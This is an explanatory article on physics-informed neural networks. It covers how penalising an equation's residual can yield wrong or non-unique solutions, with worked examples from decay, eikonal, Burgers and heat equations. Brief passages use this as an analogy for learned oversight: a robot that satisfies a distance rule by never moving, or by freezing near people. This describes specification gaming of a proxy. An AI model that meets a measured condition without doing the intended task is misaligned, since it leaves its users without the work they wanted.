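# Penalising an Equation's Residual in Training: What It Guarantees and What It Teaches About Learned Oversight

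## What does it mean to specify a solution by penalising a residual?

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a neural network trained to approximate the unknown solution of a differential equation. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output violates the equation. In the simplest version, the network is trained without examples of correct answers, using only the equation and the values the solution must take at the edges of the problem. Researchers have applied the method to fluid flow, heat transfer, electromagnetism, quantum mechanics and other fields.

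The same method is used outside physics. Engineers penalise controllers for breaking safety conditions and language models for giving inconsistent answers, and many AI systems learn from the score that another trained model, a learned overseer, assigns to their output. In each case, the designer picks a measurable condition and hopes that whatever satisfies it is what they wanted. Differential equations are a good place to examine that hope because many have known exact solutions to compare with the trained model's output.

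### Equation, residual and error

A differential equation relates a function to its own rates of change. A simple one is

$$u'(t) + u(t) = 0,$$

which requires the quantity $u$ to fall, at every moment $t$, at a rate equal to its current value. In suitable units it describes radioactive decay. On its own the equation has many solutions, since $Ce^{-t}$ satisfies it for every constant $C$. An initial condition, here $u(0)=1$, prescribes the value at the starting time and leaves only $u(t)=e^{-t}$. Partial differential equations, in which the unknown depends on several variables, need more information of this kind. To predict the temperature along a metal rod, one must know the temperature at every point of the rod at the start (the initial condition) and what happens at its two ends from then on (the boundary conditions).

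Suppose someone proposes the straight line $v(t)=1-t$ as the solution for times between 0 and 1. The line starts correctly, at $v(0)=1$. Its slope is $-1$ everywhere, so the left side of the equation becomes

$$r(t) = v'(t)+v(t) = -1 + (1-t) = -t.$$

The right side is zero, so $-t$ remains. This remainder is the residual, the amount by which a candidate fails to satisfy a condition. The error is the distance between the candidate and the intended solution, here $|1-t-e^{-t}|$.

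| Time $t$ | Candidate $1-t$ | Size of the residual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 |

Computing the residual column requires only the candidate and the equation, while computing the error column requires $e^{-t}$, the solution that a solver is supposed to find. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (De Ryck and Mishra, 2024) starts its theory from the fact that nobody can compute the error while a PINN trains, so practitioners monitor the loss instead. The paper calls this loss the "training error", which can be confusing because the loss is built from residuals. A true solution has zero residual, but PINN training relies on the converse, that a candidate with a nearly zero residual is nearly the true solution, and this needs a separate argument.

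### How training works

The network is the candidate. For the decay equation it takes a time $t$ as input and returns one number, $u_\theta(t)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters. A small network with one hidden layer has the form

$$u_\theta(t) = \sum_i a_i \tanh(w_i t + b_i),$$

and training changes the numbers $a_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$. The S-shaped function tanh is the usual choice for PINNs. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, explain why the more common ReLU function, $\max(x,0)$, serves badly here: a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its higher derivatives vanish and the penalty cannot register them.

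To compute a residual, the software must differentiate the network with respect to its input. It does so by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in a program and so returns the derivative of the network itself, free of the approximation that comes from comparing neighbouring values. For the small network above the result is

$$u_\theta'(t) = \sum_i a_i w_i\left(1-\tanh^2(w_i t+b_i)\right).$$

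This derivative depends on the same parameters as the network, so an optimiser can adjust them to change it.

The equation should hold at every moment between 0 and 1, but a computer can evaluate the residual at only finitely many, called collocation points. The average squared residual over these points approximates the average over the whole interval. For the line $1-t$ and the points 0, 0.5 and 1, the sampled average is $(0+0.25+1)/3\approx0.417$, while the true average is $1/3$. More points usually bring the two closer, though the gain slows as the number of variables grows. For midpoints of an even grid in $d$ dimensions, De Ryck and Mishra give a discrepancy that shrinks like $N^{-2/d}$ for $N$ points, so ten times as many points cut it a hundredfold in one dimension but only about threefold in four. The loss does not directly constrain the residual between the points. Langer (2026),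 in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, proved that for wide enough networks the sampled loss has infinitely many minimisers whenever it has one, wherever the points lie.

The loss adds up the squared residuals of all the conditions. For the decay equation it is

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(u_\theta'(t_i)+u_\theta(t_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\bigl(u_\theta(0)-1\bigr)^2,$$

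where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight, a fixed number that sets how much a violated initial condition costs compared with a violated equation. For a partial differential equation the standard form, as Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data*, set it out, is

$$L = \lambda_F L_F + \lambda_B L_B + \lambda_{IC} L_{IC}.$$

The three terms are the average squared residuals of the equation, the boundary conditions and the initial condition, each over its own set of sampled points. The terms vary with the problem. Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, train a PINN on a weight oscillating on a spring. The equation of motion contains a second derivative, so it needs both a starting position and a starting velocity, and their loss has a term for each.

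Finally, an optimiser reduces the loss. The basic method is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice most PINN users run refinements of this rule called Adam and L-BFGS. All of them look for a place where no small step lowers the loss further. Such a place may be a local minimum with a much higher loss than the best one available, and De Ryck and Mishra note that, because the loss surface has many valleys, nothing ensures arrival at the lowest.

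One can run the whole procedure by hand if the candidate has a single parameter. Let the candidate be $c(1-t)$, with $c$ adjustable. Its residual is $-ct$, so with the same three collocation points the loss is

$$L(c)=\tfrac{5}{12}c^2+\lambda(c-1)^2.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent starts at $c=1$, the line from the table above, where the loss is 0.417. It reaches $c\approx0.917$ after one step and $c\approx0.716$ after ten, and settles at $c=12/17\approx0.706$, where the loss is 0.294. Although the loss falls, the root-mean-square distance from $e^{-t}$ over the interval grows from 0.173 to 0.281. The loss falls because shrinking the line lowers the equation term by more than it raises the penalty for breaking the initial condition. The initial condition here is a soft constraint, meaning that it enters the loss as a penalty and can be traded against other terms.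 Raising $\lambda$ to 100 moves the minimum to $c\approx0.996$ and almost removes this trade-off. A real network is far more flexible than a line and can push both terms towards zero together, so this toy case exaggerates the problem.

It does occur in real networks. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained 64 matched pairs of PINNs on two problems in which the network has two outputs and one must equal the derivative of the other. One network in each pair had this identity built into its form (a hard constraint), while the other was penalised for violating it. In 53 pairs (83%), the penalised network reached the lower equation residual while breaking the identity beyond the permitted tolerance, so choosing by that residual would have selected the network that violated the problem's definitions. The penalty weight was only 0.001, so breaking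 the identity added little to the loss, and the study counted broken identities rather than measuring distance from the true solution. The result is best read as a reason not to compare solvers by one term of the loss, rather than as a failure rate for PINNs in general.

### Where the method came from

In 1994, before such methods were called physics-informed neural networks, Dissanayake and Phan‐Thien used a neural network to represent the solution of a partial differential equation. They imposed the equation at collocation points, which turned the problem into an unconstrained minimisation, and tried the method on two numerical examples. Basir (2022), in *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, traces the composite loss, which sums the equation and boundary residuals, to that paper and to independent work by van Milligen and colleagues on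 plasma equilibrium.

Four years later Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, removed the boundary and initial terms from the loss by writing the candidate so that it satisfies those conditions whatever the parameters are. For the decay equation their form would be $1+t\,N(t)$, where $N$ is the network, which equals 1 at $t=0$ whatever $N$ is. For ordinary differential equations, they trained networks of ten hidden units on ten evenly spaced points. The deviations from the exact solutions were small both at those points and between them. The test problems were smooth, and the error could be measured only because their exact solutions were already known.

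The method remained niche for two decades, partly because, as Leiteritz and Pflüger recall, users had to work out the gradients carefully before running an optimiser. Modern machine-learning software removed that work. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017), the preprint behind a much-cited 2019 journal article, gave the method its name and now standard recipe. Its first example was Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid motion whose solution develops a very steep front. The example used a nine-layer network with 3,021 parameters, 100 points for the initial and boundary values, and 10,000 collocation points. After about a minute of training on one graphics card, the relative error against the exact solution was 0.067%.

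The same paper shows how uneven that success was. With the network and the 100 initial and boundary points unchanged, the error was 6.6% with 2,000 collocation points, 27% with 4,000 and 0.068% with 7,000. A user without the exact solution could not have computed these errors. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. They reported that, empirically, the method gave good results for well-posed equations with a unique solution, given a large enough network and enough collocation points.

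### With measurements and without

Many PINNs also fit measured data. Suppose the decay rate $k$ in $u'+ku=0$ is unknown, but a laboratory has measured $u$ at several times. One can add the average squared mismatch between the network's output and the measurements to the loss, and let the optimiser adjust $k$ along with the network. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) developed this use in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* and called it data-driven discovery. A related use is data assimilation, in which scientists reconstruct a whole field, such as the temperature inside a body, from a few sensors.

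Doumèche and colleagues write one loss for all these cases and distinguish them by its weights. When the weight on measured data is positive, they call the task hybrid modelling. The equation may then be incomplete or slightly wrong, since it only supplements the observations. When that weight is zero, the PINN is a pure equation solver. The term "training data" can mislead here, because the 100 training points in the Burgers example were initial and boundary values taken from the problem statement, not measurements.

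The difference matters because measurements provide a check that is independent of the equation. A scientist can hold some of them back, compare the trained network with them, and reject a network that satisfies the equation but doesn't match the data. Held-back data can also help in choosing the penalty weights. Leiteritz and Pflüger suggest setting them by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts the held-back data. Basir objects that a solver has no such data, because the solution is what the user is looking for, and concludes that this makes ordinary PINNs impractical for solving equations. That conclusion is too broad given the Burgers result, but the objection stands. In a pure solver the residual is the whole specification, so the network isn't trained to meet any requirement that the residual leaves out.

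### Four questions

De Ryck and Mishra break the error of a trained PINN into parts. Under suitable assumptions they obtain a bound of the form

$$\text{error}\;\le\; C\,\bigl(\text{approximation}+2\times\text{sampling gap}+\text{optimisation}\bigr)^{\alpha}.$$

The approximation term is the loss of a good network of the chosen size over the whole region. The sampling gap is the largest difference, across all networks of that size, between the loss at the sampled points and the loss over the whole region. The optimisation term is how much higher the trained network's loss at the sampled points is than the good network's. The constants $C$ and $\alpha$, which come mainly from the equation, determine how large the error can be for a given residual.

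Approximation is usually the smallest of these concerns when the solution is smooth. Doumèche and colleagues proved that tanh networks with at least two hidden layers can match any smooth function and its derivatives, up to any chosen order, arbitrarily closely if the layers are wide enough. The bound also assumes that the equation and its conditions have exactly one solution, which needs separate examination when a designer writes the condition.

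Whether a small residual gives the intended solution therefore depends on the answers to four questions. Each question has a counterpart for a safety rule, such as one that penalises a delivery robot for every centimetre it comes closer than one metre to a person.

1. Does the condition single out what the designer meant, or do other functions satisfy the equation too, as a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the one-metre rule?
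2. Does the condition hold everywhere or only at the collocation points, and does the robot keep its distance in corridors and crowds that never came up in training?
3. Does a small violation mean a small error, or can a tiny residual go with a solution that is far off, as a robot with an excellent average distance may still hit someone once?
4. Does training reach the right minimum, or does it stall at a wrong function, as a robot may settle into freezing whenever a person appears although a safe route past them exists?

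## Does the equation single out the solution that was meant?

A function whose residual is zero at every point solves the equation. It is certain to be the intended solution only if the equation and its side conditions have just one solution. Sometimes the designer has left out a condition without noticing, and some nonlinear equations have several solutions even with all the usual conditions in place. In either case, more collocation points or a better optimiser will not help, because every solution has zero loss.

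### Missing conditions and several true solutions

Most designers would notice if the decay equation lacked its initial condition. A gap is easier to miss when the number of conditions looks right, as in

$$u''(x)+\pi^2u(x)=0,\qquad u(0)=u(1)=0.$$

The equation is second-order and has the usual two boundary conditions, but $A\sin(\pi x)$ satisfies the equation and both conditions for every $A$, including $A=0$. A network can therefore return the zero function and have a perfect loss. Some equations that engineers use to define a controller's safe states also have constant functions as solutions.

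Mathematicians have tests that rule this out in advance. Vo and Protopapas (2026), in *Variational Boosting for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, assume one called strong monotonicity. Write $F(u)$ for the residual of a candidate $u$. The test requires a fixed $\gamma>0$ such that

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(F(u)-F(v)\bigr)(u-v)\,dx\;\ge\;\gamma\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

for every pair of candidates. If $u$ and $v$ both have zero residual, the left side is zero, so they must be the same function. For the residual $-u''-ku$ with $u$ zero at both ends, the left side is at least $\pi^2-k$ times the average squared difference between $u$ and $v$. Uniqueness follows whenever $k<\pi^2$, and the guarantee disappears at $k=\pi^2$, the case above. Failing the test does not prove that several solutions exist. One of Vo and Protopapas's own examples, $-u''+100(u^3-u)=0$ with $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=2$, fails it and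 still has exactly one solution.

Nonlinear equations can have several isolated solutions. The Bratu problem,

$$u''(x)+\lambda e^{u(x)}=0,\qquad u(0)=u(1)=0,$$

is a simple model of the steady temperature in a slab where a chemical reaction releases more heat as it gets hotter. For $\lambda$ between 0 and about 3.51 it has two solutions. At $\lambda=1$ one of them peaks at 0.14 and the other at 4.09. An engineer who wants the temperature of a slab that started cold means the lower one, but nothing in the residual expresses that.

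### The eikonal equation

In the Bratu problem both solutions are smooth and satisfy the equation everywhere. Other equations have no such solution, and the designer must accept functions that violate them at a few points. The eikonal equation, which describes the travel time or distance of an advancing front, is the simplest example:

$$|u'(x)|=1 \text{ on } (0,1),\qquad u(0)=u(1)=0.$$

The intended solution is the distance from $x$ to the nearer end, $\min(x,1-x)$, which has a single peak of height 1/2. A smooth curve that starts and ends at zero must have slope 0 somewhere, but the equation requires a slope of 1 or $-1$. Every solution therefore has at least one corner, where the equation fails. If the designer allows corners, every zigzag with slopes 1 and $-1$ that starts and ends at zero also qualifies, including the intended peak turned upside down.

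A tanh network is smooth and cannot form a corner, but it can round one off. Take a zigzag with $N$ corners, and replace each corner by a smooth bend of width $d$ in which the slope passes from 1 to $-1$ or back. Outside the bends the residual $|u'|-1$ is zero. Inside them $|u'|$ lies between 0 and 1, so the squared residual is at most 1. The mean squared residual over the interval therefore satisfies

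$$\int_0^1\bigl(|u'(x)|-1\bigr)^2dx\;\le\;N d.$$

If the slope changes at a constant rate inside each bend, the integral is exactly $Nd/3$. As $d$ shrinks, the loss goes to zero while the zigzag keeps its shape. Doumèche and colleagues' approximation theorem applies to both these smooth curves and the intended one, so a wide enough tanh network can approximate either arbitrarily closely.

| Candidate | Corners | Width of each bend | Mean squared residual | Largest error |
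|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended peak | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 |
| Peak turned upside down | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 1.00 |
| Zigzag with four teeth | 7 | 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.50 |

The zigzag has the lowest loss of the three because its bends are sharper. If all the bends were equally sharp, the intended peak would have a lower loss than the zigzag, but still the same loss as the upside-down peak, since $u$ and $-u$ have the same residual.

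To select one solution, mathematicians add a small smoothing term and let it shrink:

$$|u'|-\varepsilon u''=1,\qquad \varepsilon>0.$$

At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero and $u''$ is zero or positive, so the left side is at most 0 and cannot equal 1. The solution of the modified equation therefore has no valleys, only a single peak. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, it approaches $\min(x,1-x)$. This limit is called the viscosity solution because the extra term acts like friction in a fluid. An equivalent definition, which does not use $\varepsilon$, requires $|\varphi'|\le1$ wherever a smooth curve $\varphi$ touches $u$ from above, and $|\varphi'|\ge1$ wherever one touches it from below. A horizontal line can touch the bottom of a valley from below, and its slope is 0, so any function with a valley fails the second condition.

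The standard loss discards the information that this choice depends on. The equation can also be written as $1-|u'|=0$, and adding the same term $-\varepsilon u''$ to that version selects the upside-down peak. The two versions have the same squared residual, so the training loss is the same for both.

### Burgers' equation

Burgers' equation raises the same difficulty for solutions with jumps. Without viscosity it reads

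$$u_t+u\,u_x=0,$$

where subscripts denote derivatives, and each value of $u$ travels at a speed equal to that value. Let $u$ start at 0 to the left of $x=0$ and at 1 to the right. One candidate keeps the two values and moves the jump between them at some speed $s$. Since $u$ is constant on each side, both derivatives vanish and the residual is zero everywhere off the jump. This holds for every $s$, and all these candidates satisfy the initial condition.

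Conservation narrows the choice. In the equation, $u$ is the density of a conserved quantity that flows at the rate $u^2/2$. In a long stretch around the jump, nothing enters at the left end, where $u=0$, and the quantity leaves at the right end, where $u=1$, at the rate 1/2, so the total in the stretch must fall at the rate 1/2. A jump moving at speed $s$ lowers the total at the rate $s$, so conservation requires $s=1/2$.

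There is another candidate that conserves it equally well:

$$u(x,t)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le 0\\ x/t & 0<x<t\\ 1 & x\ge t.\end{cases}$$

In the middle region $u_t=-x/t^2$ and $u\,u_x=x/t^2$, which cancel. This spreading ramp is called a rarefaction wave. There are also infinitely many mixtures of the ramp and the jump. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, $u$ can jump from 0 to $a$ at a point moving at speed $a/2$. To the right of the jump, $u$ stays at $a$ for a stretch and then climbs along a ramp to 1. The total is still correct.

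The entropy condition selects the rarefaction, which can be shown using the energy $u^2/2$. This energy flows at the rate $u^3/3$, so it leaves the right end of the stretch at the rate 1/3. With the rarefaction, the energy inside falls at exactly that rate. With the jump, it falls at only 1/4, so the jump creates energy at the rate 1/12. A real fluid always has a little viscosity, which can only remove such energy, so the entropy condition forbids solutions that create it. The condition allows jumps that lose energy. If the starting values are swapped, with 1 on the left and 0 on the right, a jump at speed 1/2 loses energy at the rate 1/12 and is the correct solution, called a shock.

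### Writing the missing condition into the loss

A standard PINN handles correct shocks badly. Suppose a smooth network approximates a jump between 0 and 1 by a straight ramp of width $d$ that moves at speed 1/2. At each moment, its squared residual integrated over space is $1/(12d)$, so the loss grows without limit as the ramp narrows, the reverse of what happens at an eikonal corner. (The loss can still miss a jump that falls between collocation points, which is a separate problem.) The pointwise loss thus discourages the false jump in the rarefaction problem only because it discourages all jumps, including the true ones.

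De Ryck, Mishra and Molinaro (2022), in *wPINNs*, replaced the pointwise residual for this reason. Their starting point is the weak form of the equation, which engineers and mathematicians already used for solutions with jumps. One multiplies the equation by a smooth test function $\varphi(x,t)$ that vanishes outside a bounded region, integrates, and moves the derivatives from $u$ onto $\varphi$:

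$$\iint\Bigl(u\,\varphi_t+\tfrac12u^2\varphi_x\Bigr)dx\,dt+\int u(x,0)\,\varphi(x,0)\,dx=0.$$

A weak solution satisfies this for every test function. The formula contains no derivative of $u$, so a jump causes no trouble. For the jump moving at speed $s$, the left side works out to

$$\bigl(s-\tfrac12\bigr)\int_0^\infty\varphi(st,t)\,dt,$$

which is zero for all test functions only if $s=1/2$. The weak form therefore enforces conservation, but the false jump at speed 1/2 and the rarefaction both still satisfy it.

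To separate them, De Ryck and colleagues train on an entropy condition due to Kruzhkov. It requires, for every constant $c$,

$$\partial_t|u-c|+\partial_xQ\le0,\qquad Q=\operatorname{sgn}(u-c)\,\frac{u^2-c^2}{2},$$

again in integrated form, now with test functions that are never negative. Take $c=1/2$ and the false jump. The quantity $|u-c|$ equals 1/2 on both sides, so its time derivative contributes nothing, while $Q$ rises from 1/8 on the left to 3/8 on the right. The left side is positive at the jump, so the condition fails. For the correct shock, with the values swapped, $Q$ falls across the jump and the condition holds.

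Nobody can try every test function, so a wPINN trains two networks together, one representing the solution and the other a test function. In each round, the optimiser first takes several steps to change the test function so that the measured violation increases, trying a list of values for $c$. It then changes the solution network to reduce the violation. Because the condition is an inequality, only deviations in the forbidden direction add to the loss. For equations with a single conserved quantity, De Ryck and colleagues proved a bound on the error at the final time. The bound is the sum of the largest entropy violation, the mismatch at the initial time and at the boundary, and a term that grows with the steepness of the network and shrinks as the test functions become finer.

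They then tested the effect of the entropy condition on its own. The initial value was $-1$ on the left and 1 on the right, for which the correct solution is a rarefaction and the false one is a motionless jump. The network found the motionless jump when trained on the weak form alone and the rarefaction when trained on the entropy condition, with the training algorithm otherwise the same. The relative error for the rarefaction was 1.3% over the whole period and 2.2% at the end.

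Gao, Huang and Di (2026), in *Efficient Weak-Entropy PINN for Solving Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, obtained the same result using a fixed set of sine and cosine test functions instead of a second network. They started Burgers' equation at $-0.2$ on the left and 0 on the right, and their network converged to a moving jump without the entropy term and to the rarefaction with it. For random initial values made of two or three constant pieces, the entropy term cut the average relative error for Burgers' equation from 3.7% to 1.8%. The term mattered more in two dimensions, where the error for a disk-shaped initial profile was eight times as large without it.

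Even when the loss includes the correct condition, training may not satisfy it. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, a later implementation of wPINNs had an average error of 9.7% on the same kind of problem, slightly worse than the 8.6% of an ordinary PINN. They attribute such results to the instability of training two networks against each other, but they developed a rival method and may not have tuned wPINNs fully. Their own method uses fixed test functions, which have a different weakness. Langer (2026) proved in *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods* that with finitely many test functions, the minimiser is not unique even when the original problem has one solution.

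For some important equations, nobody knows what the full condition should be. The entropy condition is proven to give a unique solution when there is a single conserved quantity. Gas dynamics has several (mass, momentum and energy), and Gao and colleagues describe existence and uniqueness for general systems of this kind as open. De Ryck and colleagues say it is unclear whether training with the one entropy usually available for such a system would lead to the physically relevant solution. Gao and colleagues did get accurate results on the Sod shock tube, a standard gas-dynamics benchmark, but in that case they had a reference solution to compare with.

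### Which solution does a network find?

When several functions have zero or nearly zero loss, the one the network learns depends on the optimiser and the random starting parameters. Training the network repeatedly and comparing the results can reveal this dependence. In *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi (2026) compared ten training runs for each of three problems, changing only the random starting parameters.

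The first problem was Burgers' equation with viscosity, which has a single smooth solution. All ten networks converged to it, with average errors of about 0.002. Their weights were almost unrelated, so very different weights can represent the same function. Differences in weights are therefore not evidence that the equation has several solutions.

The second was Burgers' equation without viscosity, with initial values of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the correct solution is a shock. All ten networks gave nearly the same wrong answer, with average errors between 0.135 and 0.142. Ganguly and colleagues did not analyse the cause, but a likely one is that the pointwise residual grows at a sharp jump, so the correct solution is heavily penalised whatever the network's starting point. A user without the exact solution could have mistaken the agreement of the ten runs for evidence that the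 answer was correct.

The third problem was a time-dependent eikonal equation,

$$-u_t+|u_x|=1,$$

on the interval from $-1$ to 1, with $u=0$ at both ends and at the final time $t=1$. The intended solution is $\min(1-t,\,1-|x|)$. Nine networks found it, with average errors below 0.0003, and one failed with an average error of 0.275. It is tempting to read the failure as a second solution, since the problem does have others. For example, $\min(1-t,\,|x|,\,1-|x|)$ satisfies the equation off its corners and meets every condition. The failed network did not match that function, however. At the time of the comparison, $t=0.3$, the two solutions differ by 0.7 at the centre, while the network's largest error was 0.48. Ganguly and colleagues describe the run as one that never reached a satisfactory loss. The nine successes show that training can find the intended solution when the loss does not single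 it out. They do not explain why it did, so one cannot count on the same luck with another equation.

Random starts do lead to different solutions in other problems. Zou, Wang and Karniadakis (2025), in *Learning and discovering multiple solutions using physics-informed neural networks with random initialization*, trained 1,000 networks from random starting parameters on a one-dimensional nonlinear equation. All of them reproduced the right-hand side of the equation closely, so their residuals were small, but the functions they had learned fell into two groups. Zou and colleagues then used one function from each group as the initial guess for a conventional solver, which confirmed that the two were separate solutions. A user who had trained only one network would have seen a small residual and no sign that another solution existed.

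Measurements can influence which solution a network finds without determining it. Kollias and Matzakos (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, trained networks on the motion of three equal masses under gravity. They gave the networks 90 noisy observations of an orbit in which the bodies stay at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but not the starting positions or velocities. They then used a conventional procedure to refine each result into an exact periodic orbit. Out of 100 random starts, 71 led to triangular orbits, 11 to orbits with the bodies in a line, 12 to orbits resembling another known family, and 6 to orbits they could not identify. The eccentricity of the triangular orbits, a measure of how elongated they are, ranged from 0.03 to 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the observed orbit.

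In two runs that Kollias and Matzakos describe in detail, the equation's residual differed little between the families. It contributed 0.0045 to the final loss of a network that found a line and 0.0035 to that of a network that found a triangle. The mismatch with the observations contributed 0.214 and 0.122, so it better indicated which orbit had produced the observations. When the data came from an orbit of the third family instead, the number of triangular orbits fell from 71 to 38 of 100, and the number from the third family rose from 12 to 28. Switching between two common ways of drawing the random starting parameters made no significant difference.

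### When several solutions are useful

Whether those results count as failures depends on what the researcher wanted. Someone reconstructing the observed motion would count 29 of the 100 networks as failures, because they returned solutions outside the right family. Kollias and Matzakos wanted that variety because they were searching for periodic orbits. In a second batch of 100, one network trained on triangle data led to the figure-eight orbit, in which three bodies follow one another along a single curve. After refinement, the orbit's characteristic period matched the catalogued value to seven significant digits.

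PINNs are particularly useful for finding unstable solutions. A conventional simulation that steps forward in time drifts away from such a solution because small disturbances grow. A PINN adjusts the whole solution at once to reduce the residual, so it can converge to an unstable one. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) reports new unstable solutions for several fluid equations, with largest residuals of roughly $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$. *Optimization-Based Discovery of A Non-Attracting Flow State in An Oscillating-Cylinder Wake* (2026) applies the idea to the flow behind an oscillating cylinder.

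Each candidate found by such a search needs a separate check, for example with the conventional solvers used by Zou and colleagues and by Kollias and Matzakos. The search also cannot guarantee a complete list. If a third solution attracted 0.3% of random starts, 1,000 runs would miss it about 5% of the time, and no number of runs would reveal a solution that training never approaches. In *PatternFormer*, Chang, Yin and Hao (2026) regard it as a limitation that ordinary PINNs output only one solution, and instead train a language-model-based system to list an equation's coexisting solutions together.

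A list of solutions also doesn't identify the one that was meant. Zou and colleagues found both stable and unstable flows in a cavity whose walls drag the fluid along. Both kinds satisfy the equation and its boundary conditions, so an engineer who wants to know which flow will appear in a real tank has to test each one for stability.

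## Does a zero residual at the training points mean a zero residual everywhere?

Even if the equation and its side conditions have exactly one solution, many other functions have zero residual at the collocation points.

### Ten points on the decay equation

Take $u'+u=0$ with $u(0)=1$ again, and place ten collocation points at $t=0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. A function that starts at 1, drops to 0 before $t=0.1$ and stays there satisfies the initial condition. Its value and slope are zero at all ten points, so the residual is zero at each of them and the loss is exactly zero. Yet at $t=0.5$ the function equals 0, while the solution $e^{-t}$ equals 0.607.

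The violation is all in the drop. Expanding the square and using $u(0)=1$ and $u(1)=0$ gives

$$\int_0^1 (u'+u)^2\,dt=\int_0^1\bigl(u'^2+u^2\bigr)\,dt-1.$$

The function falls by 1 within the first tenth of the interval, so its average slope there is at least 10 in size. Its average squared slope there is then at least 100, and the integral of $u'^2$ is at least 10. The integrated squared residual is therefore above 9. Adding points does not help, because with 1,000 evenly spaced points the function can drop before $t=0.001$, and the same calculation gives an integrated squared residual above 999.

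A tanh network needs only two hidden units to come very close to this function, and one of them just supplies the constant:

$$u_k(t)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\tanh\bigl(k(t-0.05)\bigr).$$

The weight $k$ sets how steep the drop is. With a penalty weight of 1 on the initial condition, one kind of loss rises while the other falls.

| Weight $k$ | Loss at the ten points | Integrated squared residual |
|---|---|---|
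| 50 | 0.043 | 15.7 |
| 100 | $8.2\times10^{-6}$ | 32.4 |
| 200 | $6.8\times10^{-14}$ | 65.7 |

This is consistent with De Ryck and Mishra's estimate that the difference between sampled and true averages shrinks like $N^{-2/d}$, because that estimate is for a fixed smooth function. The estimate's constant depends on how sharply the squared residual bends, and a network with unlimited weights can bend more sharply each time points are added. The sampling gap in their error bound is a maximum over all networks of a given size, so it is infinite when the weights are unlimited.

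### Two counterexamples from physics

Doumèche and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in two standard physical models, wherever the points lie. The first is an object of mass $m$ slowed by friction,

$$m\,u''(t)+\gamma\,u'(t)=0,$$

whose path a scientist wants to reconstruct from $n$ noisy position measurements. Suppose that at least two measurements differ and that each hidden layer has at least $n-1$ units. Then there is a sequence of networks whose sampled loss tends to zero while the true loss, with the squared residual averaged over the whole interval, tends to infinity.

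The networks in the sequence are staircases. Let the measurements be $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ at times $t_1<\dots<t_n$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between any two distinct points, counting measurement times and collocation points together. With one hidden layer, the network is

$$u_k(t)=Y_1+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{Y_{i+1}-Y_i}{2}\Bigl[\tanh\bigl(k(t-t_i-\tfrac{\delta}{2})\bigr)+1\Bigr].$$

Each term adds a step shortly after a measurement, in a gap that contains no sampled point. As $k$ grows, the steps become vertical and the stretches between them become flat. The function's derivatives then vanish at all the collocation points, and so does the residual, which contains only derivatives. Physically, the object stands still and then jumps to the next measured position. The measurements do not prevent this failure, because the function passes through all of them, noise included.

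The second counterexample uses the network purely as a solver, for a problem with a unique solution. A wire starts with a bell-shaped temperature profile, its ends stay at zero, and it cools according to the heat equation $u_t=u_{xx}$. Four units per layer are enough for the sampled loss to tend to zero while the true loss tends to infinity. In the limit, the network gives the correct temperature at time zero and a temperature of zero at every later time, just as the function in the ten-point example drops to zero before the first point.

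Neither proof depends on the positions of the training points, so arranging them in a regular grid or spreading them carefully does not rule out a false solution. The argument extends to every equation whose residual is zero wherever the candidate is locally constant. Doumèche and colleagues list motion with friction and the advection, heat, wave, Schrödinger, Maxwell and Navier–Stokes equations as examples. The decay equation is not of this type, since the constant 1 has a residual of 1, but it still has a false solution because that solution uses only the constant 0, whose residual is zero.

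### Infinitely many minimisers

Langer's theorem covers differential equations in general, and the decay equation is enough to show the idea. Let $\Phi(t)=\sin^2(10\pi t)$. Both $\Phi$ and its slope are zero at $0, 0.1, \dots, 1$. For any number $c$, the function

$$e^{-t}+c\,\Phi(t)$$

therefore has the correct initial value and zero residual at all ten points. Halfway between the points it is wrong by $c$, which can be a million.

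Langer constructs a network that serves as $\Phi$ for a general equation. The network and all its derivatives that appear in the equation are zero at every sampled point, but the network is not zero everywhere. Adding any multiple of it to a minimiser of the loss gives another minimiser. So if the loss has a minimiser, it has infinitely many, including some arbitrarily far from the true solution, whatever the penalty weights are.

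The theorem requires the activation function, the S-shaped or bent function inside each unit, to be smooth enough and to have, at some input, a non-zero value and non-zero derivatives up to a certain order. That order grows with the number of points and is 21 for the ten-point example. Tanh satisfies the condition for every order. One hidden layer is enough. With more layers, the activation must also be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, which tanh is. For an equation in $d$ variables, ReLU networks qualify if they have at least $\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil+1$ layers, counting the output layer, and no kinks at the collocation points.

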